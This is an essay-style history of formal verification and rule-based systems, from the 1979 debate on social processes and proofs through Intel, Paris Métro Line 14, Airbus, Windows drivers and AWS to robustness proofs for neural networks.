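A proof that covers machine code does not need to assume that the compiler is correct. In 2013 the seL4 team showed that the machine code an ordinary compiler had produced for their kernel matched the C code they had verified, and the 2026 proofs about image decoders and Signal also cover machine code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers proofs about machine code a real improvement, since one description of a processor can serve programs in many languages. But he thinks they solve only a small part of the problem, because people must still trust the descriptions of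 the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

People can test a model of a chip by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip. This would probably have found the 16-bit limit missing from CompCert's model. It would not have found Spectre unless somebody had thought to measure how long the instructions took. Developers can also test or verify glue code and operating systems piece by piece, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend, but some part of the system always has to deal with a network or a disk that nobody has proved anything about.

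Engineers can only reduce the probability that the physical machine fails. Reading one row of a memory chip often enough can flip bits in the next row, an effect known as Rowhammer. Error-correcting memory makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. None of these techniques helps with assumptions about the surroundings. Even if ten independent checkers accepted the proof about the level crossing, the new trains would still arrive five seconds too early.

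## Who accepted proofs, paid for them and relied on them

Even when a proof passes several checkers, people still have to decide whether to believe it and what to risk on it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail" at this step because nobody would read the proofs.

### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

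De Millo and colleagues based their argument on how mathematicians work. Almost no theorem has a complete formal derivation. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting, writes it up for referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other fields. This process tends to expose mistakes, so a theorem that survives years of it is probably true. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

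In their view, checking each step is a poor substitute. An American and a Japanese team had published contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, which were full of long calculations, and neither could find an error in the other's. Belief shifted toward the American result only when a third group reached it with a different proof.

Proofs about programs get none of this attention. They are long but shallow, contain no ideas that others would want to reuse, and each concerns a single program that will probably change soon. So people must take them on faith or ignore them. De Millo and colleagues added that requirements start out informal, so no formal method can cover the step from requirement to specification. They also doubted that anyone could specify real systems neatly. For instance, the French railways' payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

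"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes an imaginary programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The paper warns that the programmer would then remove safeguards that had seemed necessary. It calls this the Titanic effect and cites Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, as a sign that it had already begun. Euclid's designers made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

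### The replies

In November 1979 the journal printed a batch of letters as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Many of the letter writers were delighted. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience of statistical software, could not recall a time when a proof would have helped him. His expensive mistakes had been in specifications. He cited a survey of 69 organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and enhancing programs. Emergency fixes and debugging took only 17% of that time, or about 8% of the total.

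Leslie Lamport, who worked on verification, replied that a program with no argument for its correctness is only a conjecture, and that the journal should stop publishing such programs. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the article made excellent observations but argued against only the most naive supporters of verification, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

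The longest reply, which later writers attribute to a verifier named Maurer, conceded the point about requirements. Maurer expected the bugs that survived a proof to resemble a work-to-rule, in which staff cause chaos by following every instruction literally. For example, a verified program might post a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

Maurer also denied that nobody gets excited about a verification. A colleague couldn't prove that a certain sorting program always stops. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If a pair is in order, it moves one place forward. Otherwise it swaps them and moves one place back, unless it is already at the start, in which case it moves forward. Because its position, I, goes up and down, progress is hard to see. Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs anywhere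 in the list that are in the wrong order. The quantity that works is

2U − I + 99

Moving forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, which reduces the quantity by 2, and moving back adds 1, so the net fall is again 1. A swap at the start of the list reduces the quantity by 3. The quantity can't go below zero, so the program must stop. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague.

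The idea takes a few lines to explain, even when the formal proof that uses it is long. For the rest of the proof, Maurer compared verifiers with compilers. Programmers had once translated their programs into machine code by hand and disliked the thought of a machine doing it. By 1979 people trusted compilers and nobody read their output.

Thirty years later Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, added the stronger argument that some mathematical proofs had become too long for other mathematicians to check. The classification of finite groups took about a hundred authors and more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the best way to pack spheres, the reviewers worked on it for three years and reported that they believed it but couldn't check it thoroughly. Because this social process had failed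 to verify his proof, Hales set out to have a proof assistant check it, and he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

### Proofs of millions of lines

The proofs about open-source libraries that the AI model Claude wrote in 2026 come to 180 million lines, according to Smith. One person reading 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 900 years to read them, so De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such proofs.

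They were wrong that unread proofs are worthless. Some attempts to prove the libraries safe uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed, and a developer can confirm such a bug by running the program, without reading a proof. They also saw no reason why proving a modified program correct should be easier than starting again, but the seL4 team could repair its proof after small changes with a tiny fraction of the original effort.

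Trust in a proof still depends on other people, though they now examine different things. People rebuilt and rechecked the Riemann proof, and people found and repaired the fault in Lean behind the false Collatz disproof. Readers of a proof about a program can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions, which are much shorter than the proof. This works only if the people who rely on the proof find out what was specified and assumed, which buyers of a British microprocessor had trouble doing.

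### VIPER

W. J. Cullyer, C. Pygott and J. Kershaw designed the VIPER processor in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, for uses such as civil aircraft and nuclear power stations. They deliberately kept it simple. It had few instructions, allowed no ordinary interrupts, and stopped if it detected an illegal state. They planned from the start to have it formally verified, and described it at several levels of detail so that a proof could link each level to the next.

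Avra Cohn of Cambridge University did much of the proving under contract. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes how far the work had got.

| Level | What it describes | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | what each instruction does to memory and the visible registers | the standard for the others |
| Major state | the sequence of events that carries out an instruction | proved to match the top level |
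| Block model | units such as the decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the signals between them | behaviour worked out by proof, but not yet compared with the top level |
| Gates | the circuit itself | checked by simulation, with no formal proof |

The completed proof between the top two levels would not have exposed a mistake in the formula for the arithmetic unit, because both descriptions used the same formula and the proof did not depend on what the unit did. The top level also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the chip times out waiting for memory, so no proof against that level could cover either case.

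Cohn received the block model partly as a diagram, which she had to turn into logic with some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, deduced plausible results from the wrong circuit, and found the mistake only later, through an unsystematic inspection. She also found small errors in the designers' top two descriptions that were not in the finished chips. This was lucky for the users, but it suggests that the manufacturers had worked from different documents, so the proof was only loosely connected to what they built. The chips were on sale before she began work on the block model.

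The advertising mentioned none of this. One brochure offered a formal specification "and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another claimed that the proof extended down to the gates. Cohn thought the second claim could be called false. She supported verification and praised the designers for making their work public, but guessed that a proof at this level of abstraction contributed little to the safety of a whole system. She warned against letting the word "verified" create a false sense of security.

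Others agreed with her about the gap. Brock and Hunt (1991), who built verified hardware themselves, found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER*, a paper from the designers' side, concedes that the proof was incomplete and that, strictly speaking, nobody can prove anything about a physical device. It gives informal argument, simulation and tests as the reasons for remaining confident in the chip.

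In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a company that had marketed VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented what it had proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, but the court would have had to decide what a customer may understand by "proof". Cohn used the word to mean a chain of valid steps in an explicit logic, which nobody had completed for VIPER. But most mathematicians use it to mean an argument that convinces informed readers, as De Millo and colleagues had insisted, and the designers could have defended more of the claim under that definition. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw this as a fundamental disagreement.

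The ministry's interim standard for safety-critical software, published in April 1991, defined "formal proof" and "rigorous argument" separately, so later contracts could state which one the customer was paying for. This was probably more useful than a judge's ruling on one brochure would have been.

### The Orange Book and Digital's security kernel

The US Department of Defense tried to create demand for proofs. In 1983 it published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators placed each product in one of seven classes, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). To reach A1, a vendor needed a mathematical model of its security policy, a formal specification of the system, and a proof or similarly strong argument that the specification obeyed the policy. The vendor also had to show that the code matched the specification, but could do so informally, so even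 A1 did not require a proof about the program itself.

Digital Equipment Corporation, the company that used XCON, began work on an A1 system in 1981. Its security kernel let one VAX computer run several operating systems at once while keeping their data apart, so an agency could put secret and unclassified work on the same machine. The team searched thoroughly for leaks. For example, a program with access to secrets could signal a 1 by keeping the machine's internal connections busy and a 0 by leaving them idle, and another program with a good clock could read the message from its own delays. Digital's engineers therefore made the clocks slightly random, which blurred the signal.

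By the end of the 1980s customers were trying out the kernel, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 before selling a copy. Members of the team later gave mostly commercial reasons: forecast sales were low, export controls would have kept out many foreign buyers, and customers increasingly wanted networked workstations, which the kernel did not serve well. Government policy did not help, because it called for only class C2, four classes below A1, in many federal systems by 1992. Vendors could reach C2 without any proof, so an agency could publicly support A1 and then buy a cheaper system that arrived sooner.

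This shows that a technical standard needs a buyer who will refuse the alternatives. We can't tell from it whether the kernel would have been as secure as its designers hoped.

### Darlington

Canada's nuclear regulator was in effect such a customer, because it could refuse to let a reactor start. Each of the four reactors at Ontario Hydro's Darlington station has two independent shutdown systems, both triggered by software. In the late 1980s the regulator could not satisfy itself that this software was safe, so it called in the computer scientist David Parnas.

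Parnas proposed a review based on tables, with the work divided among separate groups:

1. People who understood the reactor wrote tables showing what the software should do for every combination of inputs.
2. Programmers went through the code and, without using those tables, wrote their own tables of what each part actually did.
3. A third group compared the two sets, by hand, and had to show that they agreed or record the difference.
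4. Auditors checked the work of the others.

In an invented example, the requirements table specifies a reactor shutdown at a pressure of 10 units or more, while the table made from the code shows a shutdown only above 10. A tester might never try exactly 10, but comparing the tables will reveal the difference if both are accurate.

The review took a few dozen person-years and delayed the first reactor by months. The delay probably cost more than the labour. An 880-megawatt reactor produces about 21,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative $40 per megawatt-hour, that is worth roughly $850,000, or $25 million a month, while 40 person-years at $100,000 each come to $4 million. Ontario Hydro could have avoided much of the delay by writing the tables before the code.

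In 1990 the regulator allowed the Darlington reactor to run, but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software because it was too hard to maintain. People had read the software's verification line by line because the station could not open otherwise, although De Millo and colleagues had thought no one could force himself to read the verification of a real system, however high the stakes.

### The rise and fall of the expert-system vendors

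Expert systems attracted far more money, much of it from governments. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from the early 1980s to 1992 and cost roughly $400 million, aimed to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, the co-founder of DENDRAL, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about it in a 1983 book. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) describes the book as inflationary prose that succeeded in directing money into AI research. Feigenbaum had also co-founded two of the companies that stood to benefit, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Britain responded to the Japanese project with the Alvey programme, which combined government and industry money. The Japanese project fell short of its goals, and American fears of being overtaken proved unfounded.

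The vendors rose and fell within about a decade. Many had written their products for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the Lisp programming language. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do much of the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Phillips also lists founders with little business experience, software that did not fit customers' existing systems, and confusion over whether a company was selling a product or consulting. Many vendors sold tools for building expert systems to customers who lacked the skill to use them.

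The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a 2018 meeting at which several of the founders discussed what had gone wrong and disagreed a good deal. Brad Allen of Inference remembered sales of a million dollars a month almost as soon as its product shipped. He came to see this as an illusion, because government money had paid for much of the early interest and many customers were only trying the technology out. Doug Lenat thought the tools were too complicated, and recalled that customers began by switching off the best features. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives, and Feigenbaum thought AI had been too obscure to attract first-rate managers.

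Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, gave a more technical reason: a rule base goes out of date within a year or two unless somebody maintains it. Feigenbaum had once asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what to tell Americans about Japan's experience with expert systems. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

Founders may prefer to blame managers and markets rather than their own idea, although Gill, who surveyed individual systems, also blamed people and organisation more than wrong answers. Burt Grad, who chaired the meeting, kept asking the founders why relational databases had become an enormous industry when expert systems had not. Bad management can't be the whole explanation, since plenty of database companies failed too and others took their place. A more likely explanation is that businesses already had the orders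 and payroll to put in a database, but had to create an expert system's contents through months of interviews.

### Hoare's question

By the mid-1990s most companies were running their business on software that nobody had proved correct, and it mostly worked. Tony Hoare, who had done as much as anyone to make proof possible, discussed this in his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He wrote that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliable programs to severely limit what people could build. He cited a study by MacKenzie of deaths linked to computers and reported that software errors had caused only about ten of them, mostly through wrong doses of radiation.

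Hoare's answer was that programmers had done what other engineers do. They reviewed designs carefully, ran tests aimed at likely faults, and kept removing errors from products already in wide use. They also over-engineered their systems. Telephone exchanges, for example, ran extra programs that kept checking the tables of calls in progress and reset anything inconsistent, so that a bug might drop one call instead of stopping the exchange. Proof had played only a small direct part. He thought it had contributed more by giving programmers better ideas, such as stating what must be true at each point in a program.

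This is close to what De Millo and colleagues had recommended in 1979, and Hoare was generous to admit it. But these methods work best against faults that show up in ordinary use. An attacker looks for an input that no customer would ever type, so years of satisfied customers are poor evidence that no such input exists.

### Investment and warnings in 2026

The threat of attacks is now one of the main arguments for investing in verification. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, raised $6 million. Theorem's Jason Gross told VentureBeat that AI was making attacks much cheaper, and that failing to verify critical systems might now count as gross negligence. Gross has a commercial interest in this argument, but courts do sometimes judge a company's care by the precautions it could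 have afforded.

Late in 2025, Kleppmann still called formal verification "a bit of a fringe pursuit" but expected AI to make it mainstream (*Prediction*, 2025). Investors seem to expect this too. In March 2026 Axiom, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion (The Indian Express, *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, 2026). Its rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion. &Truth raised $70 million in its first round, in October (Kim, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, 2026). Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, 2026).

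These sums reflect expectations, as the money for expert systems did in 1983, but the new companies have better evidence. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that a tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months. Sun has since joined &Truth, whose chief scientist, Ilya Sergey, used Claude to verify Move's borrow checker.

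People with long experience of verification are more cautious. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, told interviewers that developers may get a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications too. This is the Titanic effect again, and it is more plausible now than in 1979 because a team that gets a proof overnight may never have read the theorem, while a team that spent eleven person-years on one knew what it had left out. Apple is conservative about updating its verified cryptographic library because each review takes so long.

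Will Wilson of Antithesis said that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more bugs in the verified code. Antithesis sells testing, so Wilson has a commercial interest in this claim, but Fonseca and colleagues had found similar results in their study of verified systems.

Sergey compares verification to designing a bridge, where engineers' calculations guarantee the structure before anyone builds it. Maurer made the same comparison in 1979 and wrote, incorrectly, that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had collapsed because designers in those days gave no thought to proving that bridges would stand. Its designer had used the most advanced theory available to calculate how far the deck would bend in a steady side wind. The theory did not cover the twisting that wind could cause, and in November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a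 moderate wind twisted it apart.

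## Where rules and proofs did deliver

Some engineers did get guarantees that lasted for decades, but they usually proved something much narrower than "the system works". Several of these efforts began only after an expensive failure.

### Intel after the Pentium bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. On a faulty chip, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip divided roughly as people do on paper, looking up each digit of the answer in a table and then correcting the remainder. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. Only about one random division in nine billion gave a wrong answer, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find the fault. Intel took a charge of $475 million, mostly to replace chips. As McLellan (2019) recounts in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, management responded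 "don't ever let this happen again", and in 1996 Intel began proving properties of the unit that does such arithmetic.

The main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator runs a circuit on particular bits, whereas a symbolic one uses letters and works out a formula for each output. For a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, the formulas are "a and b" for the carry and "exactly one of a and b" for the sum. Comparing these formulas with the specification covers all four possible inputs at once. This saves little work for such a small circuit, but an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one.

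Intel largely replaced simulation with proof when it checked the execution cluster of the Core i7, launched in 2008. This part of the processor computes the results of more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks each instruction. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, reports that the team proved each result matched a formal specification for every input, given certain assumptions about the rest of the chip. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was about the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger.

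Three bugs still reached manufactured chips, fewer than from any other cluster, and tests of the full chip caught two more before manufacture. Two of these five bugs were missed because the team had not finished the relevant proofs in time, and the other three because the specifications were wrong. In one of those three cases, the cluster followed its protocol with the memory system exactly, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error report.

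Kaivola and colleagues also turned every assumption about the cluster's surroundings into an automatic check, which ran whenever anyone simulated the full chip. Many assumptions needed correction. The engineers of the level crossing could have used a similar check, such as an alarm that goes off when a train arrives less than 30 seconds after the sensor fires.

The proofs covered the results of calculations but didn't model the caches through which Spectre later leaked secrets. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021), formal verification of execution clusters had been standard at Intel for two decades, but security became a greater focus only after Spectre. Bar Kama and Kaivola used symbolic simulation to search for leaks and found potential ones that nobody at Intel had known about.

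### Paris Métro Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. RATP, which runs the Métro, chose the B method for the line because of problems in Lyon, according to slides from Atelier B (2021), a tool for that method. Planners in Lyon had decided to automate Line D after construction had begun, and the automatic pilot ran into budget and schedule problems. RATP, the national railways and a research institute put €3 million into a five-year programme to make the prototype tool fit for industry.

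In B, engineers write an abstract model with an invariant, then refine it until a translator can turn it into ordinary code. At each stage the tool generates proof obligations, small statements that somebody must prove. Suppose, in an invented example, that T is the set of track sections that may hold a train and C is the set of sections that a train has permission to enter. The invariant is that no section is in both:

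C ∩ T = ∅

An operation that gives permission for section s adds it to C, which produces the obligation

if C ∩ T = ∅, then (C ∪ {s}) ∩ T = ∅

This is false when s is in T, so the proof fails until the engineer adds the condition that s is not in T.

Line 14 produced about 27,800 such obligations. Software proved most of them, and people handled the rest. The developers reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official saying in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", and says it was still running the line after the 2024 extension. CLEARSY sells Atelier B, so it has an interest in this record, but a serious accident on a driverless line in Paris would have been hard to hide. The method also spread. Siemens' *B in large scale projects* (2007) shows roughly three times as many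 proof obligations for New York's Canarsie Line, and *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* mentions many other installations worldwide.

The proofs didn't cover the brakes or the sensors. If a sensor misses a train, the section that train occupies may be absent from T, and the invariant can hold while two trains collide. RATP needed other protection against such failures, including fail-safe equipment and a way of encoding data so that the computer could detect its own hardware faults.

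### Airbus flight software and Windows drivers

The B method requires engineers who are willing to build a system around its proof. Two other tools automatically checked ordinary C code, but for much weaker properties.

Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001 to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or storing a number too large for its space. The second kind of error had destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on a desktop computer. The team then extended the tool to the A380's software.

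Astrée works out which values each variable could have. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between 0 and 100, and the program sets y to x + 1. Then y lies between 1 and 101, so dividing by y is always safe. If the program divides by x − y, the ranges alone allow any divisor from −101 to 99, including 0. But x − y is always −1, so a warning here would be a false alarm. A tool that also tracks the difference between two variables avoids it. Cousot and colleagues added many such refinements, which reduced the false alarms on one early test program from about 1,200 to 11.

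Much of this success depended on the kind of program. Flight control code repeats the same cycle of reading sensors and moving the control surfaces, and it avoids features of C that are hard to analyse. Someone also has to supply the ranges of the sensor readings. And a program can pass the analysis and still do the wrong thing, as the logic that delayed the brakes at Warsaw could have.

Microsoft had a different problem, because other companies wrote many of the drivers that connect Windows to printers, disks and other devices. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2006), in *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers*, attribute 85% of Windows XP crashes to driver bugs. Their Static Driver Verifier, based on a research project named SLAM, checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows. One rule is that a driver must not take a lock it already holds, or release one it doesn't hold.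 Consider this fragment, simplified from a standard example:

repeat: take the lock; old := n; if there is a request (release the lock; n := n + 1)
until n = old; then release the lock

The checker proceeds like this:

1. It ignores n and old at first, and finds a route that breaks the rule: there is no request, so the driver keeps the lock, goes round again and takes it twice.
2. It checks whether that route is possible. Without a request, n still equals old, so the loop ends. The route is impossible.
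3. It adds the fact "n = old" to its model and searches again. This time it finds no violation.

When SLAM found a possible path through a driver's code that broke a rule, it reported the path to the developer as a bug. On one large class of drivers, 25.7% of the first version's alarms were false. By 2010 the figure was under 4%, and Microsoft made the check compulsory for Windows 7 device drivers. SLAM analysed only one thread at a time and relied on a hand-written model of Windows. It also checked only the rules it was given, so a printer driver could pass and still print the wrong page. But one set of rules served thousands of drivers, which spread out the effort of writing them.

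### Amazon's designs and access policies

Engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, have used model checking on their designs since 2011, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). They write the designs in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language. In the database DynamoDB, model checking found a sequence of 35 steps that could have lost customers' data and that few testers would have thought to try.

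Many AWS engineers found TLA+ too mathematical. Brooker and Desai explain in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that teams increasingly use P, which describes a system as communicating state machines. In 2023 AWS added a tool that compares the logs of running systems with their P models, since a correct design doesn't guarantee a correct program. Brooker and Desai also credit the models with making systems faster. For instance, engineers cut the network round trips needed to commit a distributed database transaction from 2 to 1.5, because they could check that the change was safe.

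These models can miss failures caused by load. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and customers send each failed request three times. If a brief fault makes requests fail at a normal load of 900, the retries raise the load to 2,700. The service stays overloaded after the fault ends, even though every component follows its rules. Brooker and Desai report that such failures are among the main causes of cloud outages, and that AWS increasingly uses simulation to study them.

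Access policies are better suited to proof. Each customer writes rules about who may read or change what, and a tool named Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula. A solver can then answer questions about every possible request, such as whether a policy lets the public read a file. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, extended this to combinations of policies. In their example, a user named Ace in account 111 wants to read photos that belong to account 222. The request succeeds if

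Ace's own policy allows it, and the photo policy allows either Ace or account 111

provided that no policy explicitly forbids it. An analysis of the photo policy alone would wrongly conclude that Ace has no access if the policy names only the account. The combined tool now answers about two million requests a week inside Amazon.

Nobody has proved that the tool's model matches the engine that actually grants access. Barnett and colleagues compared the two on about 1,500 generated cases and found no differences, but they found two gaps in Amazon's documentation, which AWS then corrected. AWS designed Cedar, a newer policy language, to be suitable for proof from the start. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes proofs about a Lean model of the language. With either tool, a company can still write a policy that works as written but gives access to the wrong person.

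The latest project is a component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on AWS's Graviton5 processors. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announces a proof of properties including confidentiality, integrity and the absence of run-time errors. So far the proof covers only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS wrote the component in a restricted subset of Rust to make it easier to verify, and plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

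### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

All this expertise did not prevent a large outage on 20 October 2025. Customers' programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, gives a transcript of a talk by Craig Howard of Amazon, who explained how the addresses disappeared. Three identical programs, each in a different location so that one could fail safely, installed plans that listed the current addresses. Then:

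1. Unusual delays left one program holding an old plan.
2. It installed the old plan over a newer one.
3. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was out of date, although it was now in use.
4. DNS returned no addresses, so customers could not connect.

The disruption to the region lasted nearly a full day, according to *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025).

Amazon had never modelled this part of DynamoDB. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) reports that when engineers did so afterwards, they found that the original design was sound and that small later changes had introduced the fault. A model built at design time would therefore have passed, and would have helped only if somebody had updated and rerun it with each change. Amazon used an AI assistant to check whether the new model matched the code, which could make such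 upkeep easier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* mentions a plan to apply formal methods to similar systems.

### Drug alerts and product configurators

Rule-based programs also lasted, mostly in narrower jobs than MYCIN's. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the program typically compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and displays a warning if a rule applies. A rule that two drugs interact doesn't depend on the other rules, so maintainers can add such a rule without the surprises that XCON's maintainers faced. The program can guarantee that a warning appears whenever a listed combination is in the patient's record, but not that the list or the record is complete.

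Drug safety software also can't guarantee that anybody acts on its warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care. The researchers also reviewed a sample of those overrides to see whether they were reasonable.

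| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians ignored allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to ignore the allergy alerts and usually wrong to ignore the kidney alerts. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the ignored alerts were useful. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

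A hospital could make alerts harder to override. In a 2010 study, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. Clinicians who encountered the block dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

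Guarantees were easier to give for product configurators, because manufacturers decide which options can be combined. Modern configurators mostly use constraints instead of rules that fire in sequence. If a car's tow bar requires a large radiator and the sports package excludes one, the program can reject an order for both even if nobody wrote a rule about that pair. In the early 2000s, Carsten Sinz, Wolfgang Küchlin and colleagues applied automated proof to the rules for Mercedes cars to find options that no customer could order and parts that no valid car could contain. The method finds contradictions among the rules, but engineers still have to update the rules for each new model and check that the parts really fit.

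### Conditions for success

Six conditions might explain why these projects did better than the failures. The ratings below are rough judgements, and "stable" refers to the task, not the code.

| Case | Property easy to state | Digital on both sides | Stable | Faults costly | Tool mostly automatic | Designed for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's execution cluster | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
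| Line 14 | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Astrée on Airbus code | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Windows drivers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AWS access policies | yes | yes | mostly | yes | yes | no |
| Drug alerts | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| MYCIN | no | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| XCON | partly | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| DynamoDB's DNS software | yes | yes | no | yes | unused | no |

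Rules and proofs were more likely to succeed when the property to be checked was easy to state, although engineers partly created this advantage by choosing what to prove. Microsoft, for example, checked whether device drivers used locks correctly, but not whether they worked well overall. The seriousness of possible faults mainly explains why somebody was willing to pay for the work. It doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, since prescribing the wrong antibiotic is serious too.

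Designing a system for verification helps, but Intel verified circuits whose code was written with little regard for it. Kaivola and colleagues describe the code as so heavily optimised that it was often "almost wrong". The verifiers had to find an invariant with roughly 800 parts. Intel could afford this work because it sold millions of processors and could reuse much of the work for the next one. A company with a single product and equally awkward code might reasonably have given up.

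Line 14 also fits badly because trains and passengers aren't digital. The A320 at Warsaw had the same difficulty with its wheels and the water on the runway. But RATP controlled much more of its surroundings than the airline did. Its trains ran in a closed tunnel, and platform doors kept people off the track. If the software could not establish that it was safe to continue, it could usually stop the train. An aircraft that has just touched down has no equally safe option. Success may therefore depend on whether somebody can control or monitor the world outside the computer, which is easiest when the boundary is digital.

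The DynamoDB outage is a harder case. "Never return an empty list of addresses" is easy to state, both sides were digital, and Amazon had the tools and the specialists. Two conditions were unfavourable, because Amazon had not designed the software for checking and the software kept changing in small steps. But Intel faced both conditions too, and its proofs survived many such changes because the company reran them every week. Amazon had no proof or model of this software to rerun.

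## Mathematical specifications for AI systems

After Amazon's DNS software failed, engineers could write a model of it because people had designed it. Nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network in that way. A training program adjusts the network's weights, which may number in the millions or billions, until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. These examples are often the only specification.

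Running a network takes only ordinary arithmetic, though, so people can prove theorems about it. The difficulty is finding theorems worth proving.

### Proofs about a trained network

The best-studied property is local robustness. A network that labels pictures is robust at a picture x if every picture within a small distance ε of x gets the same label as x:

for every x′, if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x)

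The distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. Robustness matters because an attacker can often fool a network with a change too small for a person to notice.

Robustness is still a weak property. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, just as a function that always returns an empty list satisfied the specification for sorting. A proof also covers only pictures close to the ones somebody chose. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change many pixel values by a lot, so the shifted photograph falls well outside the range the proof covers.

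The simplest way to prove robustness is interval arithmetic, which follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone:

a = ReLU(2x − 1)
b = ReLU(x + 1)
output = b − a

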